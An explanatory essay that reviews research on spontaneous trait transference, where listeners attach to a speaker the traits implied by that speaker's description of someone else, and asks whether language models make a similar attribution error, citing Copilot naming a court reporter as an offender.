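# Do language models transfer described traits onto the people describing them?

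## Trait transference and the similar error in language models

When one person describes another's actions, listeners tend to think the speaker has the traits those actions imply. Social psychologists call this error spontaneous trait transference and have studied it since the 1990s. Large language models make mistakes that look similar. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, named a German court reporter as the offender in cases the reporter had covered. It is an open question whether the resemblance is more than superficial. Nobody appears to have published a study that runs the human experiment on a language model, so findings about people apply to models only by analogy.

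Suppose that Mary tells a colleague that her friend Adam never votes. The colleague will probably conclude that Adam is apathetic, but may also come to see Mary as apathetic, even though she only talked about Adam. Researchers call Adam the actor, the person whose behavior is described. They call Mary the communicator, the person who describes someone else's behavior, as a reporter, witness, narrator or gossip does.

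The conclusion about Adam is a spontaneous trait inference. *New Bottles for New and Old Wine* (Orghian, 2017) defines this as the tendency to infer personality traits from other people's behaviour without intention or awareness. These inferences are spontaneous to varying degrees. The review covers experiments in which people inferred more traits when they read for meaning than when they inspected the surface features of sentences, and one in which 14 percent of participants reported thinking about traits.

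The impression of Mary is an example of spontaneous trait transference. *Re-examining Spontaneous Trait Transference from an Attributional Perspective* (2025) limits the definition to communicators. Orghian's definition also covers a bystander, or anything else irrelevant that is present when the listener takes in the description. In *Two faces are better than one*, Goren and Todorov describe ordinary inference as binding a trait to the actor's face, and transference as binding it to an irrelevant person's face. The term "binding" is also useful for language models, where it means keeping track of which property in a text belongs to which person.

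The colleague may have stored only an associative link, a connection in memory formed because Mary and apathy turned up together, with nothing about how they are related. Or the colleague may have stored an attribution, a judgement that Mary is apathetic or that apathy explains something she did. Someone with only the link might feel cool towards Mary without being able to say why.

### Two memory tests

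Asking a listener directly whether Mary is apathetic suggests the idea, so experimenters prefer to look for traces of the trait in the listener's memory. They mostly use two procedures.

The savings-in-relearning method goes back to the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who found that people relearn old material faster than they learn new material, even when they seem to have forgotten it. Donal Carlston and John Skowronski adapted the method to traits in 1994. In Orghian's description, participants first look through photographs of people, each with a short passage about something that someone did, and the experimenter asks them only to memorise the material or become familiar with it. They then do a task meant to muddle their recall of the passages. Next, they memorise pairs of photographs and trait words. Finally, they see the photographs alone and try to recall the word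 that went with each.

In a transference trial, a participant would see Mary's photograph with her remark about Adam, then memorise the photograph paired with the word "apathetic", and later try to recall the word from the photograph. If the participant tied apathy to Mary on the first reading, recall should be better than for a new face with a new word, because part of the learning is already done. Familiarity alone could produce some of this advantage, called the saving, so experimenters add a stricter comparison with a face and a trait that the participant has encountered before, but never together.

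Todorov and Uleman (2002), in *Spontaneous trait inferences are bound to actors' faces*, counted mistakes instead, using a false-recognition test. Participants memorise faces paired with sentences about behaviour, then see each face again beside a trait word and decide whether that word was in the sentence. On the key trials, the sentence only implied the trait, so "yes" is a false memory. Participants made this mistake more often when the trait fitted the face's sentence than when it was unrelated to that sentence, or when the same trait appeared with a different familiar face. The result held when participants saw 120 behaviours for five seconds each, and also for behaviours they could no longer recognise or recall.

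*Spontaneous trait inference and transference* (Ramos, Garcia-Marques and Hamilton, 2018) used names instead of photographs. Participants read sentences such as "Paul Campbell said that his friend Isaac can speak three different languages." After four minutes of anagrams, they saw a name with a trait word and decided whether the word had been in that person's sentence. Paul's name might appear with "intelligent", which his sentence implied but did not contain, or with a trait implied by somebody else's sentence. Participants might remember "intelligent" without linking it to anyone, so the errors show a link to Paul only if they are more frequent for the trait from his own sentence than for traits from other sentences.

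For actors, participants falsely recognised the matching trait 52 percent of the time and a mismatched one 35 percent. For communicators, the figures were 37 and 45 percent, a difference that runs opposite to what transference predicts and could easily be due to chance. Ramos and colleagues argue that a photograph makes the communicator conspicuous enough for a link to form, and that a name alone does not. The experiment tested only 52 students, each with two matching and two mismatching trials for communicators, so it could have missed a weak transference effect. Still, the result weakens the case for extending the human finding to language models. A model reading a news story usually gets names without faces, and transference did not appear in the human experiment closest to that condition.

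In both tests, participants may infer the trait only when they are tested. Orghian points out that a participant who sees "intelligent" beside a name may think back to the sentence and draw the conclusion then. The results for forgotten sentences are evidence against this but do not rule it out, because the trait word can remind participants of typical behaviours, which can in turn remind them of the sentence. Orghian also notes that single words such as "chess" or "library" can call up "smart" whatever the rest of the sentence means, without the reader inferring anything about anybody. Researchers can control for this by using a sentence that rearranges the same words so that they no longer imply the trait. In Orghian's experiments, this word effect influenced tests given immediately after each sentence but not the delayed false-recognition test.

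### How large the ordinary effect is

At least for actors, there is plenty of evidence that people spontaneously infer traits from behavior. *Spontaneous Trait Inferences From Behavior* (Bott, Brockmann and colleagues, 2022) pooled 86 publications with 13,630 participants and found an average effect of 0.59 (95% CI 0.53 to 0.66).

The number is a standardised difference. For each participant, take the score with the implied trait (say, the rate of false recognitions) and subtract the score with a control trait. Call the result D. The effect size is then

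d = (mean of D) / (standard deviation of D)

so 0.59 means that the average difference is a little over half as large as the typical spread of that difference from one participant to the next. If D follows a bell curve, about 72 percent of people will have a value above zero, which is how Bott and colleagues translate the figure. The other 28 percent would show nothing or the reverse. By the standards of the field this is a sizeable effect, since the median in social psychology is about 0.36. It describes a group, however, and permits only a loose guess about any single listener.

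The effect was 0.75 in tests of false recognition and 0.62 in tests of savings in relearning, but averaged 0.38 in tests given immediately after each sentence, so the trait evidently persists beyond the moment of reading. Participants told only to memorise the material still showed an effect of 0.65. The effect was 1.16 for those told to form an impression, though that figure rests on just five results. Published and unpublished studies found almost the same effect (0.60 and 0.59), so publication bias is unlikely to have created it. Results still varied considerably between publications, and even within the same sample.

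All of these figures concern Adam, the actor. Bott and colleagues included only studies of traits that people inferred about the person who acted, so 0.59 does not estimate the effect for Mary, the communicator. According to Orghian, the first transference experiments, in 1995, found an effect roughly half as large for communicators as for actors.

### Where a language model could confuse the two

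A language model learns by predicting text. Its developers split an enormous body of writing into short pieces called tokens, and at each position in the text the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Mathematically, this lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to encode grammar, facts and styles of writing. They also come to reflect co-occurrence, the appearance of two words or names in the same stretch of text, whatever relation the text states between them. The training procedure doesn't label one name as the offender's and another as the reporter's, so the model learns that distinction only as far as it helps prediction. When an obscure name almost always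 appears near words such as "abuse" and "sentenced", the model may learn the name's association with those words more easily than the person's role. Developers later train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its answers, which alters the same weights.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a user that a court reporter is a convict. If it answered without consulting any sources, the confusion is in its weights. There is then no single passage to check the answer against, and anyone else who asks may be told the same thing.

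Many chatbots, however, search the web before answering and copy the pages they find into the model's input. A retrieved article may name the reporter at the top and then describe a crime. If the model attributes the crime to the reporter, it has misread a document in its input, and the user can confirm the mistake by opening the page.

A model can also make this error with the prompt, the text that the user supplies. If a user describes a brother's gambling, the model may fail to separate the user from the brother and give advice suited to a gambler. In a related failure called semantic leakage, a concept in the prompt influences output to which it should be irrelevant. Another is treating a quoted insult as the user's own opinion, which confuses what philosophers call use (saying something oneself) with mention (quoting or reporting it).

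The prompt and any retrieved pages make up the context, the text the model has when it answers. An experimenter can partly separate errors caused by the context from errors caused by the weights. If the model still makes the false claim with web search off and nothing in the prompt to suggest it, the claim comes from the weights. Errors about invented people must start from the supplied text, because the weights can hold nothing specific about them. The separation is imperfect because the weights also affect how the model interprets that text, and a name with grim associations in the training data may bias how it reads an innocent page.

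Participants in a savings or false-recognition experiment can no longer see the sentence when they are tested, so they answer from memory. A model working from a prompt or a retrieved page still has the full text. If it gives Adam's trait to Mary anyway, a failure to bind the trait to the right person is a better explanation than forgetting. Errors that come from the model's weights are closer to the human case, though months of training on billions of documents is very different from reading one sentence for five seconds.

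### When a description is evidence about the describer

Some conclusions about communicators are reasonable, because what people choose to talk about can reveal something about them. Mary may bring up Adam's record because it infuriates her, which would make her the opposite of apathetic, or she may mention it with a shrug because she does not vote either. Her tone can help a colleague tell which.

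Language models can also use such clues. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) found that models could infer personality traits from what people post. The clues may be weak, however. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), the best model's estimates of whether a speaker was generally trusting had a correlation of just 0.15 with the questionnaire scores, accounting for about 2 percent of the variation between people. A model can still give a weak clue a little weight without making an error.

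Trait transference means attributing a trait to someone without grounds. *Spontaneous Trait Transference from Dogs to Owners* (2004) shows how it can look the same from outside as an inference made for a reason. Participants judged people more nervous if they believed them to own a Chihuahua and more aggressive if they believed them to own a Doberman. Some participants thought that owners pick dogs that resemble them, which is a reason for the judgment whether or not it is true. But when the experimenters made it clear that the people did not own the dogs and merely happened to be in the same place, participants who had dogs of their own still transferred the traits.

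An inference about a describer is therefore an error only when nothing in the text supports it. The court reporter is an easy case because articles that identify someone else as the offender are no evidence that the reporter is guilty, though they are decent evidence that the reporter knows the courts. A user who writes about "a friend" with a drinking problem is a harder case. The friend is sometimes the user, so a model that allows for both possibilities has not made a mistake.

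Experimenters can remove the grounds for the inference. Participants in one of the 1998 transference studies were told that the photographs and descriptions had been paired at random, and Goren and Todorov told theirs that certain faces had nothing to do with the behaviour. Transference persisted, though it was weaker than ordinary inference. In a comparable test of a language model, the experimenter would have to tell the model that Mary's remark was assigned to a speaker at random. If the model is left to assume that the speaker chose the remark, a higher rating for apathy could still be a sensible guess about the sort of person who says such things.

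## How people attach described traits to the describer

Psychologists discovered transference by accident, as Shin (2017) recounts in *When You See Others Talk About a Person You Like or Dislike*. In experiments published in 1995, Donal Carlston, John Skowronski and a colleague were studying what people infer about actors. Some participants saw photographs of communicators, each paired with a description of someone else who was not pictured. The relearning test showed that these participants had linked the trait in the description to the communicator's face.

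Orghian describes a related 1974 experiment in which listeners thought better of a person who relayed a message they agreed with than of one who relayed a message they disagreed with, even though they knew the messenger did not necessarily share its views. That experiment measured overall approval, but the 1995 finding was narrower and stranger, in that an account of someone else's honesty linked the speaker to honesty in particular.

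### The four studies of 1998

Skowronski and Carlston, now working with Lynda Mae and Matthew Crawford, published four studies of the effect in 1998. Study 1 used the relearning test again and showed that the link between communicator and trait persists over time, as it would probably need to in order to affect anyone's reputation. But relearning shows only that participants memorize "honest" more easily beside the communicator's face, which they could do without having any opinion about whether the communicator is honest.

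Study 2 therefore measured opinions. The experimenters asked participants only to familiarize themselves with photographs and accompanying short texts. In some texts, the pictured person described his or her own behavior. In others, the pictured person described an acquaintance of the opposite sex, who did not appear in any photograph. Two days later, participants rated the people in the photographs on the traits. Orghian gives the effect as 0.74 for people who had described their own acts and 0.35 for those who had described an acquaintance.

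Both figures are differences between the average ratings of people whose text implied the trait and people whose text did not, measured in standard deviations. If ratings in each group follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.35 means that a random rating from the first group is higher than one from the second about 60 percent of the time. At 0.74 this rises to about 70 percent, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. So describing someone else slightly changed how listeners saw the speaker, and the change was still present after two days, but it was too small to detect reliably in a single listener.

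Participants in Study 2 could have had a sensible reason for their ratings. The communicators were describing people they knew, and friends often resemble each other. Participants may also have believed that people see their own faults and virtues in others, so that somebody who calls an acquaintance lazy is probably lazy too. In Study 3, the experimenters removed both reasons by telling participants that the photographs and descriptions were paired at random. According to Shin, they also said that the messages were made up and did not come from the people pictured. Participants still linked the traits to the faces.

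This is the most telling of the four studies. The instruction removed any good reason to connect the face with the trait. But people often go on using information after being told it is worthless, so a participant who forgot or ignored the instruction could still have reasoned about friends and resemblance.

Study 4 found the effect again with more naturalistic material. The check was useful because people rarely hear gossip as a photograph with a typed paragraph.

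General liking does not seem to explain the results either. Orghian lists the 1998 paper among several that found a good impression spread from the implied trait to other pleasant traits for actors but not for communicators. For instance, a man who described a friend's clever act might seem cleverer without also seeming friendlier.

### Could listeners be mixing up the two people?

The ratings might instead reflect memory errors. A participant who sees dozens of faces and texts might forget that the woman in one photograph was describing her neighbor's act, and remember it as the woman's own. The participant would then be making an ordinary inference about someone from their actions, but about the wrong person.

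Carlston and Skowronski (2005) tested whether transference comes from confusion about who did what. According to Orghian, they made the communicator's gender differ from the actor's and gave participants extra time with each item, but neither change noticeably weakened transference. In other experiments, transference also appeared when each participant saw only self-descriptions or only descriptions of others, and so could not confuse the two. It appeared again when participants rated each person immediately after reading the text, which left little time to forget who had done what.

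In the same 2005 paper, however, Shin reports that transference disappeared when participants had to circle "self" or "other" just before each rating. Participants were poor at remembering which was right, so many had evidently lost track of the roles by then. This confusion may add to the effect in delayed tests, but it cannot explain the ratings that participants made immediately.

Transference may not always be half as strong as ordinary inference. Orghian recorded participants' eye movements in two studies that used false recognition. Participants looked more at the actor's face than at an irrelevant person's, as expected if the actor mattered more to them, but inference and transference did not differ in size. Participants who looked more often at actors' faces also made more of the false recognitions that indicate inference, while looking at the irrelevant face was not associated with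 transference.

*You are cruel even if he did it* (Orghian, Ramos and Garcia-Marques, 2018) found that readers activate the trait from the behavior in a similar way in both situations. When transference is weaker, the difference therefore probably arises later, when readers connect the trait to a person, rather than when they infer it from the behavior.

### Communicators the listener already knows

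Participants in the 1998 studies knew nothing about the people in the photographs except what they read in the texts, so even an irrelevant remark might have affected their impressions. Listeners in ordinary life usually know something about the speaker, which might protect the speaker from the effect.

*Spontaneous Trait Transference to Familiar Communicators* (Mae, Carlston and Skowronski, 1999) reports three studies of this effect. The communicators were celebrities, as Shin notes. Participants linked these familiar people to the traits in their remarks and also attributed the traits to them, even when a trait clashed with what participants already knew about the person.

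Experimenters measure transference as a difference between conditions, so one remark can slightly lower the rating of a celebrity famous for generosity without overturning that reputation. Knowing a celebrity from television also differs from knowing a sister or a colleague, about whom a listener has years of first-hand evidence. The studies show that fairly shallow familiarity does not prevent transference, but they do not establish whether close acquaintance does.

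### Dogs and their supposed owners

People can attach a trait to someone who has said nothing. In *Spontaneous Trait Transference from Dogs to Owners*, participants who owned dogs transferred a breed's supposed traits even to people who just happened to be in the same place as the dog, while participants without dogs did not.

The second group complicates the result of Study 3, where participants kept linking traits to faces after they had lost any reason to do so, because this group stopped. Perhaps dog owners have firmer ideas about the temperament of each breed, so seeing a Doberman brings "aggressive" to mind more strongly and they link the trait to whoever is nearby. That would fit the idea that a trait has to be active in the perceiver's mind before the perceiver can attach it to the wrong person. But a difference between two subgroups can easily be due to chance, and this one needs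 to be replicated before it can count as strong evidence.

### People who write about others online

Shin studied the same question with social media posts. The 370 participants, recruited online, imagined starting a new job. They read four statements about each of four colleagues that made the colleague seem pleasant ("Nick likes to help new colleagues to incorporate"), unpleasant ("Ellie often insults the secretary") or neither. They then read four Twitter messages in which strangers described something the colleagues had done.

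The strangers who wrote the messages had common names and Twitter's default picture, so no face could influence the participants. One group read messages that implied honesty, politeness, intelligence and dedication. Another read messages that implied impatience, laziness, sloppiness and cheapness, and a third read about behavior that implied no particular trait. Participants rated each writer from 1 to 7 on every trait, using four near-synonyms per trait. The writer's name was bold and underlined in the question to prevent misunderstandings.

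Participants rated the writer higher on seven of the eight traits, all except honesty, when the message had implied the trait than when it had implied nothing.

The result is weaker evidence of transference than it looks. A message that implies no trait is a lenient comparison, because someone who praises a colleague's manners may simply seem nice and so be rated higher on politeness, intelligence and everything else. A stricter test would compare a writer who praised politeness with one who praised dedication, to see whether each was rated higher on the trait they had praised. The writers had also apparently chosen what to post, and someone's public complaint about a colleague's impatience may be a decent reason to think the writer impatient. Unlike the experimenters in Study 3, Shin did not tell participants that the messages had been assigned to writers at random, so some of the difference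 could be sensible inference.

Shin was mainly interested in how the reader's feelings about the colleague affect the reader's judgment of the writer. One hypothesis was that strong feelings, positive or negative, would draw attention to the colleague and so weaken transference. The other came from Fritz Heider's balance theory, according to which people prefer their likes and dislikes to be consistent. If a stranger praises Nick, a reader who likes Nick should like the stranger more, and a reader who dislikes Nick should like the stranger less.

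The data favored balance theory. Five of the eight traits showed the pattern it predicted, two more came close, and none showed the pattern that the first hypothesis predicted. With all the traits analyzed together, the writer's rating was 0.13 points higher (95% CI 0.08 to 0.19) for each additional point of liking for the colleague on a seven-point scale. That comes to about 0.8 points between the most disliked colleague and the most liked.

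When Shin analyzed the traits separately, using each participant's own degree of liking, the balance pattern held for all four pleasant traits but not for the unpleasant ones, where three of the four statistical models had no reliable explanatory power. The dependence on liking may also help explain the exception for honesty. Readers who liked the colleague rated a writer who described an honest act as more honest, and averaging over liked and disliked colleagues could conceal this difference.

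A reader who discounts praise for a disliked colleague is probably doing more than associating the writer with a trait. Study 3 is still the cleaner source for the size of transference itself.

### Names without faces

The experiment by Ramos and colleagues used the stricter comparison that Shin's lacked and found no transference. People also appear mostly as names in the text that language models process, so this null result needs a closer look than its size would normally justify.

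Each of the 52 students read twelve sentences for five seconds apiece. The experimenters told them the sentences came from interviews with the people named. Six were about the named person (the actor), as in "Christopher Allen visited a sick friend in the hospital". In the other six, the named person (the communicator) described a friend. Four sentences of each kind implied a trait. The other two of each kind contained the trait word, so that "yes" would sometimes be the correct answer. Participants answered correctly on 67 percent of the sentences containing the trait word, with no clear difference between actors and communicators, so they had not simply paid less attention to the sentences about friends.

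Half the students were told to memorize the material and half to form an impression of the person named at the start of each sentence. The instructions made no difference for actors or communicators. Ramos and colleagues had used names rather than faces partly because a face may prompt people to form an impression whatever their instructions. Names are less likely to do this, so they take the result as a sign that people routinely link traits to actors. They also caution against reading much into the lack of a difference, which is reasonable with 26 students in each group.

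The best-supported result is that actors and communicators had different effects. The gap between matched and mismatched traits was 17 points for actors and minus 8 for communicators. If the two roles had the same effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred experiments (F(1,50) = 7.25, p = .009). This does not show that the effect for communicators was zero.

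The uncertainty around each gap can be worked out roughly from the test statistics:

95% interval ≈ gap ± 2.01 × (size of gap / t)

For actors, t was 2.04, which gives an interval from about 0 to 34 points. For communicators, the paper gives only p = .21, which in a two-sided test corresponds to a t of about 1.27 and an interval from about −21 to +5 points. The data are therefore compatible with transference of a few points, but hard to reconcile with an effect of 8 or 9 points, half the gap observed for actors.

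Even the finding for actors is shaky. The paper gives p = .03 for its t of 2.04, but a two-sided test would give about .047, just under the usual .05 threshold. The 46 degrees of freedom imply 47 participants instead of 52. The effect size for actors was 0.30, about half the average of 0.59 that Bott and colleagues found across all kinds of test. With only two matched and two mismatched trials for each role, chance strongly affects each participant's score, and this alone would shrink a standardized effect. But names may also weaken the link to actors, in which case the experiment does not show that faces matter only for communicators.

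Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group that saw faces, which is a serious gap. They rely on earlier experiments to establish that transference occurs with photographs, but those experiments also differed in their sentences, participants and procedures. If the same twelve sentences had produced transference beside photographs but not beside names, the face would be the obvious explanation.

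The null result might come from the presence of a named actor rather than the absence of a face. In the photograph experiments, the communicator is usually the only person shown, and the actor is unseen. In the sentence about Paul Campbell and his multilingual friend Isaac, both men are named, and Isaac's name appears right next to the description of the act.

### A conflicting result with names

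Another experiment contradicts the idea that transference needs a face. Shin reports that in a 2016 study with Joseph Walther, transference occurred whether writers on social media were shown with a picture, an avatar or only a name. The average effect was 0.56, larger than the 0.35 for communicators in Study 2 of 1998, and it did not differ between pleasant and unpleasant traits.

The results may conflict because the tests differed. The 2016 study and Shin's study a year later compared messages that implied a trait with messages that implied none, so both may have measured a general good or bad impression of the writer. In the names experiment, students said whether a word had been in a sentence and never rated anyone. The comparison with traits from other sentences also removed any effect that wasn't specific to the name in question. People could well rate the writer of a kind message as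 kinder without having a particular memory link between the writer's name and the word "kind".

A test on a language model would have the same problem. A model asked to rate the writers of Shin's messages could reproduce the human result just by judging the tone of each message. The result would be weak evidence of transference unless the model associated each writer with the trait in that writer's own message more than with equally pleasant traits in other people's messages.

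Ramos and colleagues suggest, based on their null result, that radio listeners probably won't attach the trait to a politician who attacks an opponent, though television viewers would. They also suggest that gossips should show their faces only when saying something nice. The prediction is testable, but the 2016 study gives some reason to doubt it, and Ramos and colleagues did not compare hearing a speaker with seeing one.

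### Replication and sample size

Several laboratories have found transference. Carlston, Skowronski and Mae produced much of the early evidence, but Todorov and the researchers in Lisbon and Michigan worked independently of them. In five studies that Orghian summarizes, Todorov and Uleman showed the actor's face alongside a randomly chosen person's. In all five, false recognition was stronger for the actor, but some link to the other person remained.

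But nearly all of this work changed the material or the test. Such changes help show how general an effect is, but they make failures hard to interpret, since any of them could be responsible. No one seems to have published a large, preregistered direct replication of the 1998 studies with the original materials, or to have pooled the transference experiments as Bott and colleagues pooled those on actors. They found ordinary inference generally robust to concerns about publication bias, but we can't assume the same is true of inferences about communicators.

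Small samples make the gap more worrying. Shin planned for about 40 participants in each of nine conditions, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.56 between two conditions. If the true effect were 0.35, each condition would need about 100 participants for the same chance. This was less of a problem for Shin's basic comparison, which combined conditions and had roughly 120 people on each side, but the comparisons between liked and disliked colleagues did not have groups that large.

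The names experiment fell much further short of the number of participants it needed, and Ramos and colleagues call for a larger replication. If transference with names has an effect size of 0.15, half of what they found for actors, the experiment had a little under a 20% chance of detecting it with 52 participants. An 80% chance would have required about 350.

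## Whether association alone explains the human effect

Psychologists mostly agree that Mary's colleague comes to associate her with apathy, but they disagree about Adam. According to the one-process view, the colleague associates Adam with apathy in the same way, only more strongly. According to the two-process view, the colleague also judges that Adam is apathetic, which takes a different kind of thinking.

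If one process produces both effects, the transference in Mary's case is ordinary impression formation applied to the wrong person, and whatever strengthens one effect should strengthen the other. If there are two processes, transference is the effect that remains when the listener makes no judgment.

### The case for two processes

In 2005, Carlston and Skowronski argued for two processes. On their account, both effects begin when a listener infers a trait while understanding a behavior. If the person in view is the actor, the listener then uses general knowledge about why people act as they do and stores a labeled link, such as "apathy is a property of Adam". If the person in view is the communicator, the listener stores only an unlabeled associative link.

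Inferences about actors should then resemble deliberate judgments of character in ways that transference does not. One example is the halo effect, in which a good impression spreads to other pleasant traits. In the experiments that Orghian reviews, participants rated people on the trait that a behavior implied, such as "helpful", on another pleasant trait, such as "smart", and on an unpleasant one, such as "rude". The halo effect occurred for actors but not for communicators. Two-process theorists reason that people have informal theories about which traits go together, and apply them only to someone they have judged to be helpful.

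Another resemblance is the extra weight people give to bad behavior. Most people return a lost wallet, so keeping one reveals more about a person than handing it in. Carlston and Skowronski found this negativity effect for actors but not for communicators. If bad behavior simply attracted more attention, as an associative theorist could argue, the communicator's link to the trait would presumably be stronger as well.

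Matthew Crawford, Skowronski and two colleagues tried to interrupt the judgment directly in *Interfering with inferential, but not associative, processes underlying spontaneous trait inference* (2007). Participants saw photographs of people with descriptions of behavior. Some of the people pictured were describing themselves, and others were describing somebody else. Asking participants to decide whether each person was lying weakened the link between self-describers and their traits in a relearning test and lowered participants' ratings of self-describers on those traits. It changed neither measure for people who described others. According to Orghian, the effects for the two groups ended up about the same size.

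Crawford and colleagues conclude that participants who were busy judging honesty did not judge the trait, which left only the associations. Their third study produced results inconsistent with the simpler explanation that the extra task used up mental capacity. The experiments are also evidence against the idea that listeners mistake communicators for people describing themselves. If they did, the question about lying should have weakened transference too.

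Four studies in *Inference making and linking both require thinking* (Wells, Skowronski and colleagues, 2011) also failed to separate the effects by capacity. They suggest that both effects depend on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. These results seem to conflict with the view that linking is effortless, but a shortage of capacity could interfere earlier, when listeners infer the trait from the behavior. They have to do this before they can link the trait to anybody, and so before the two proposed processes diverge.

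Some of the evidence for two processes has a statistical weakness. Transference was a little under half as strong as ordinary inference in the 1998 ratings. If halo and negativity effects shrink in proportion, detecting them in communicators takes more than four times as many participants as detecting them in actors, because the required number rises with the square of the ratio. A null result for communicators could therefore simply reflect too small a sample. The lie-detection result is harder to explain this way. If the task had weakened inference and transference in proportion, inference would have remained about twice as strong, but the two ended up roughly equal.

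### A superstitious banana

John Bassili has argued in work going back to 1976 that association is enough to explain the effect. The best-known evidence comes from *Spontaneous Trait Associations and the Case of the Superstitious Banana* (Brown and Bassili, 2002), which paired inanimate objects with descriptions of behavior that implied a trait. Participants linked the traits to the objects, for example associating a banana with "superstitious".

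Participants could hardly have attributed superstition to a banana. Brown and Bassili conclude that the links in transference form independently of the processes people use to understand others. Most two-process theorists can accept this, because they already regard transference as associative. The banana result is a bigger problem for their evidence about actors. If the relearning method can detect a link between a trait and a banana, a positive result for Adam does not show that participants judged him to have the trait.

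The finding is also easy to exaggerate. Brown told The Varsity, the University of Toronto's student newspaper, that people probably do not often form such associations (*Bananas and black cats*, 2002). They do so only when the object is active in working memory as they learn about the trait. Brown also thought that people could make themselves seem honest by describing others as honest, but only until their listeners knew them better. The 1999 experiments with celebrities cast some doubt on that limit.

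### Where the two effects diverge

Orghian and colleagues found in *You are cruel even if he did it* that listeners infer the trait equally well whoever they see, which is consistent with both views. The details are in the manuscript version in Orghian's thesis.

In the first experiment, 90 participants memorized 48 pairs of faces and sentences. A blue frame meant the face belonged to the actor, and a red frame meant a computer had paired the face and sentence at random. In the false-recognition test, participants wrongly remembered the trait a sentence implied more often with that sentence's face than with another face. The gap was 18 percentage points for actors and 11 points for randomly paired faces. The evidence that these gaps differ is borderline, because the manuscript's p = .028 is one-sided and a two-sided test would give about .055.

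In the second experiment, 67 participants saw two versions of each sentence, one containing the trait word and one only implying it, and chose the version they had studied. If they had inferred the trait more readily for actors than for random faces, they should have confused the two versions more often with actors. For sentences that only implied the trait, they chose correctly 82 percent of the time with actors and 83 percent with random faces. This supports the idea that both cases begin with the same step, inferring the trait from the sentence.

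One result from the first experiment is hard to explain by association alone. Some sentences stated the trait outright, such as one calling a man lazy for watching television all day. When participants later saw one of these traits, the gap between the face it had appeared with and another face was 41 points for actors but only 6 points for random faces, which could easily be chance. If simple co-occurrence explained transference, a word printed beside a face should form at least as strong a link as a word the reader has to think of, yet transference nearly disappeared when the word was printed.

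Orghian found a similar pattern in a separate experiment with communicators instead of random faces. The gap was 37 points for actors and 9 for communicators, and the 9-point gap could again have been due to chance. The figure for actors is somewhat inflated because Orghian had excluded participants who did badly on the actors' explicit sentences. Orghian speculates that people can hold back a link when they notice that a stated trait belongs to somebody else. If so, they are using information about who has the trait, which an account based only on co-occurrence leaves out.

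### A network that only associates

The most detailed defense of association is a computer model called MATIT (Model of Associative Trait Inference and Trait Transference). In *A Connectionist Model of Spontaneous Trait Inference and Spontaneous Trait Transference*, Orghian, Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2015) tried to reproduce the differences between the two effects without any process of attribution.

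MATIT is a small network of nodes. Each node represents one behavior, one trait or one person, and each has a link of adjustable strength to every other node. When the modelers present a behavior with a face, they give those nodes some activation from outside. The activations in each presentation add up to one, to represent limited attention, so more for one node means less for the others. Each node also receives activation through its links:

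int_i = sum over all j of (w_ij × a_j)

Here int_i is the internal input to node i, a_j is the activation of node j, and w_ij is the strength of the link from j to i. The network learns by using this internal input to predict the outside input, ext_i, and correcting its errors. After each presentation, every link changes according to the delta rule:

Δw_ij = ε × (ext_i − int_i) × a_j

The learning rate, ε, sets the size of the correction. If the links predict too little activation, they grow, and if they predict too much, they shrink. (The thesis prints a_i at the end of the rule but defines a_j in the text. With a_i, the attention given to a face would not affect how strongly the face came to activate a behavior, and the simulations would not work.)

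The network first needs the general knowledge that certain behaviors imply certain traits. Suppose that the modelers present "never votes" together with "apathetic" and give each node 0.5. The thesis works through such a case with a learning rate of 0.01. The link starts at zero, so the internal input is also zero:

Δw = 0.01 × (0.5 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.0025

On the second presentation, the network predicts a little of the activation, and the correction is slightly smaller:

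Δw = 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.0025) × 0.5 = 0.00248

The link is about 0.0050 after the second presentation and about 0.020 after eight. (Strictly, the internal input on the second presentation is 0.5 × 0.0025, but this makes no visible difference.) The simulations used a learning rate of 0.1 for general knowledge, which produces a link of about 0.18 after eight presentations.

Next, the network goes through the equivalent of the human memorizing task. The modelers present each behavior once with a face, using a learning rate of 0.4. For an actor, the behavior and the face each receive 0.5. For a communicator, the behavior still receives 0.5, but the face has to share the rest with the actor, who is mentioned but not pictured, so each gets 0.25. Leaving aside the small random strengths that the links start with, the links from face to behavior become:

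actor: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10

communicator: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05

In the test, the modelers activate a face and a trait at 0.5 each and measure the resulting activation of the behavior node, which they treat as the counterpart of false recognition. The right face should add 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 for an actor and 0.025 for a communicator. Across 50 simulated participants, the average gap between right and wrong faces was 0.05 for actors and 0.02 for communicators.

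The first simulation therefore reproduced an effect about twice as large for actors. This ratio comes from the modelers' choice to give the actor's face twice as much activation, which the rule turned into a link twice as strong. The result shows that a difference in attention could produce the human pattern, but it is not evidence that such a difference exists.

The model also may not represent a link between a person and a trait at all, because its output depends on the face reactivating the behavior. Yet Todorov and Uleman found false recognition of traits even for behaviors that participants could no longer recognize or recall. Taken literally, the delta rule would even weaken the direct link from face to trait during the memorizing task, since the trait node receives internal input but no external input.

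### What the other simulations show

The second and third simulations use the same network with different amounts of attention. In the second, the actor and an irrelevant person appear together, which reduces or eliminates transference in people. The third represents the lie-detection task. The last column below gives the difference in the behavior node's activation between right and wrong faces.

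| Simulated situation | Behavior | Tested face | Other person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 0.05 |
| Communicator alone | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Both pictured, actor tested | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Both pictured, irrelevant person tested | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | about 0 |
| Lie detection, actor | 0.1 | 0.9 | none | 0.02 |
| Lie detection, communicator | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

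When both people were pictured, transference in the network was no longer detectable, though the rule implies that it shrank to a gap of about 0.01 rather than disappearing. The effect for actors also fell, from 0.05 to 0.04. The second face did not have a detectably different effect on actors and irrelevant people (p = .82). Orghian and colleagues consider this the wrong comparison for their purpose. But experimenters had found that the actor's presence reduces transference without affecting inference, and a model of that finding should reproduce the difference.

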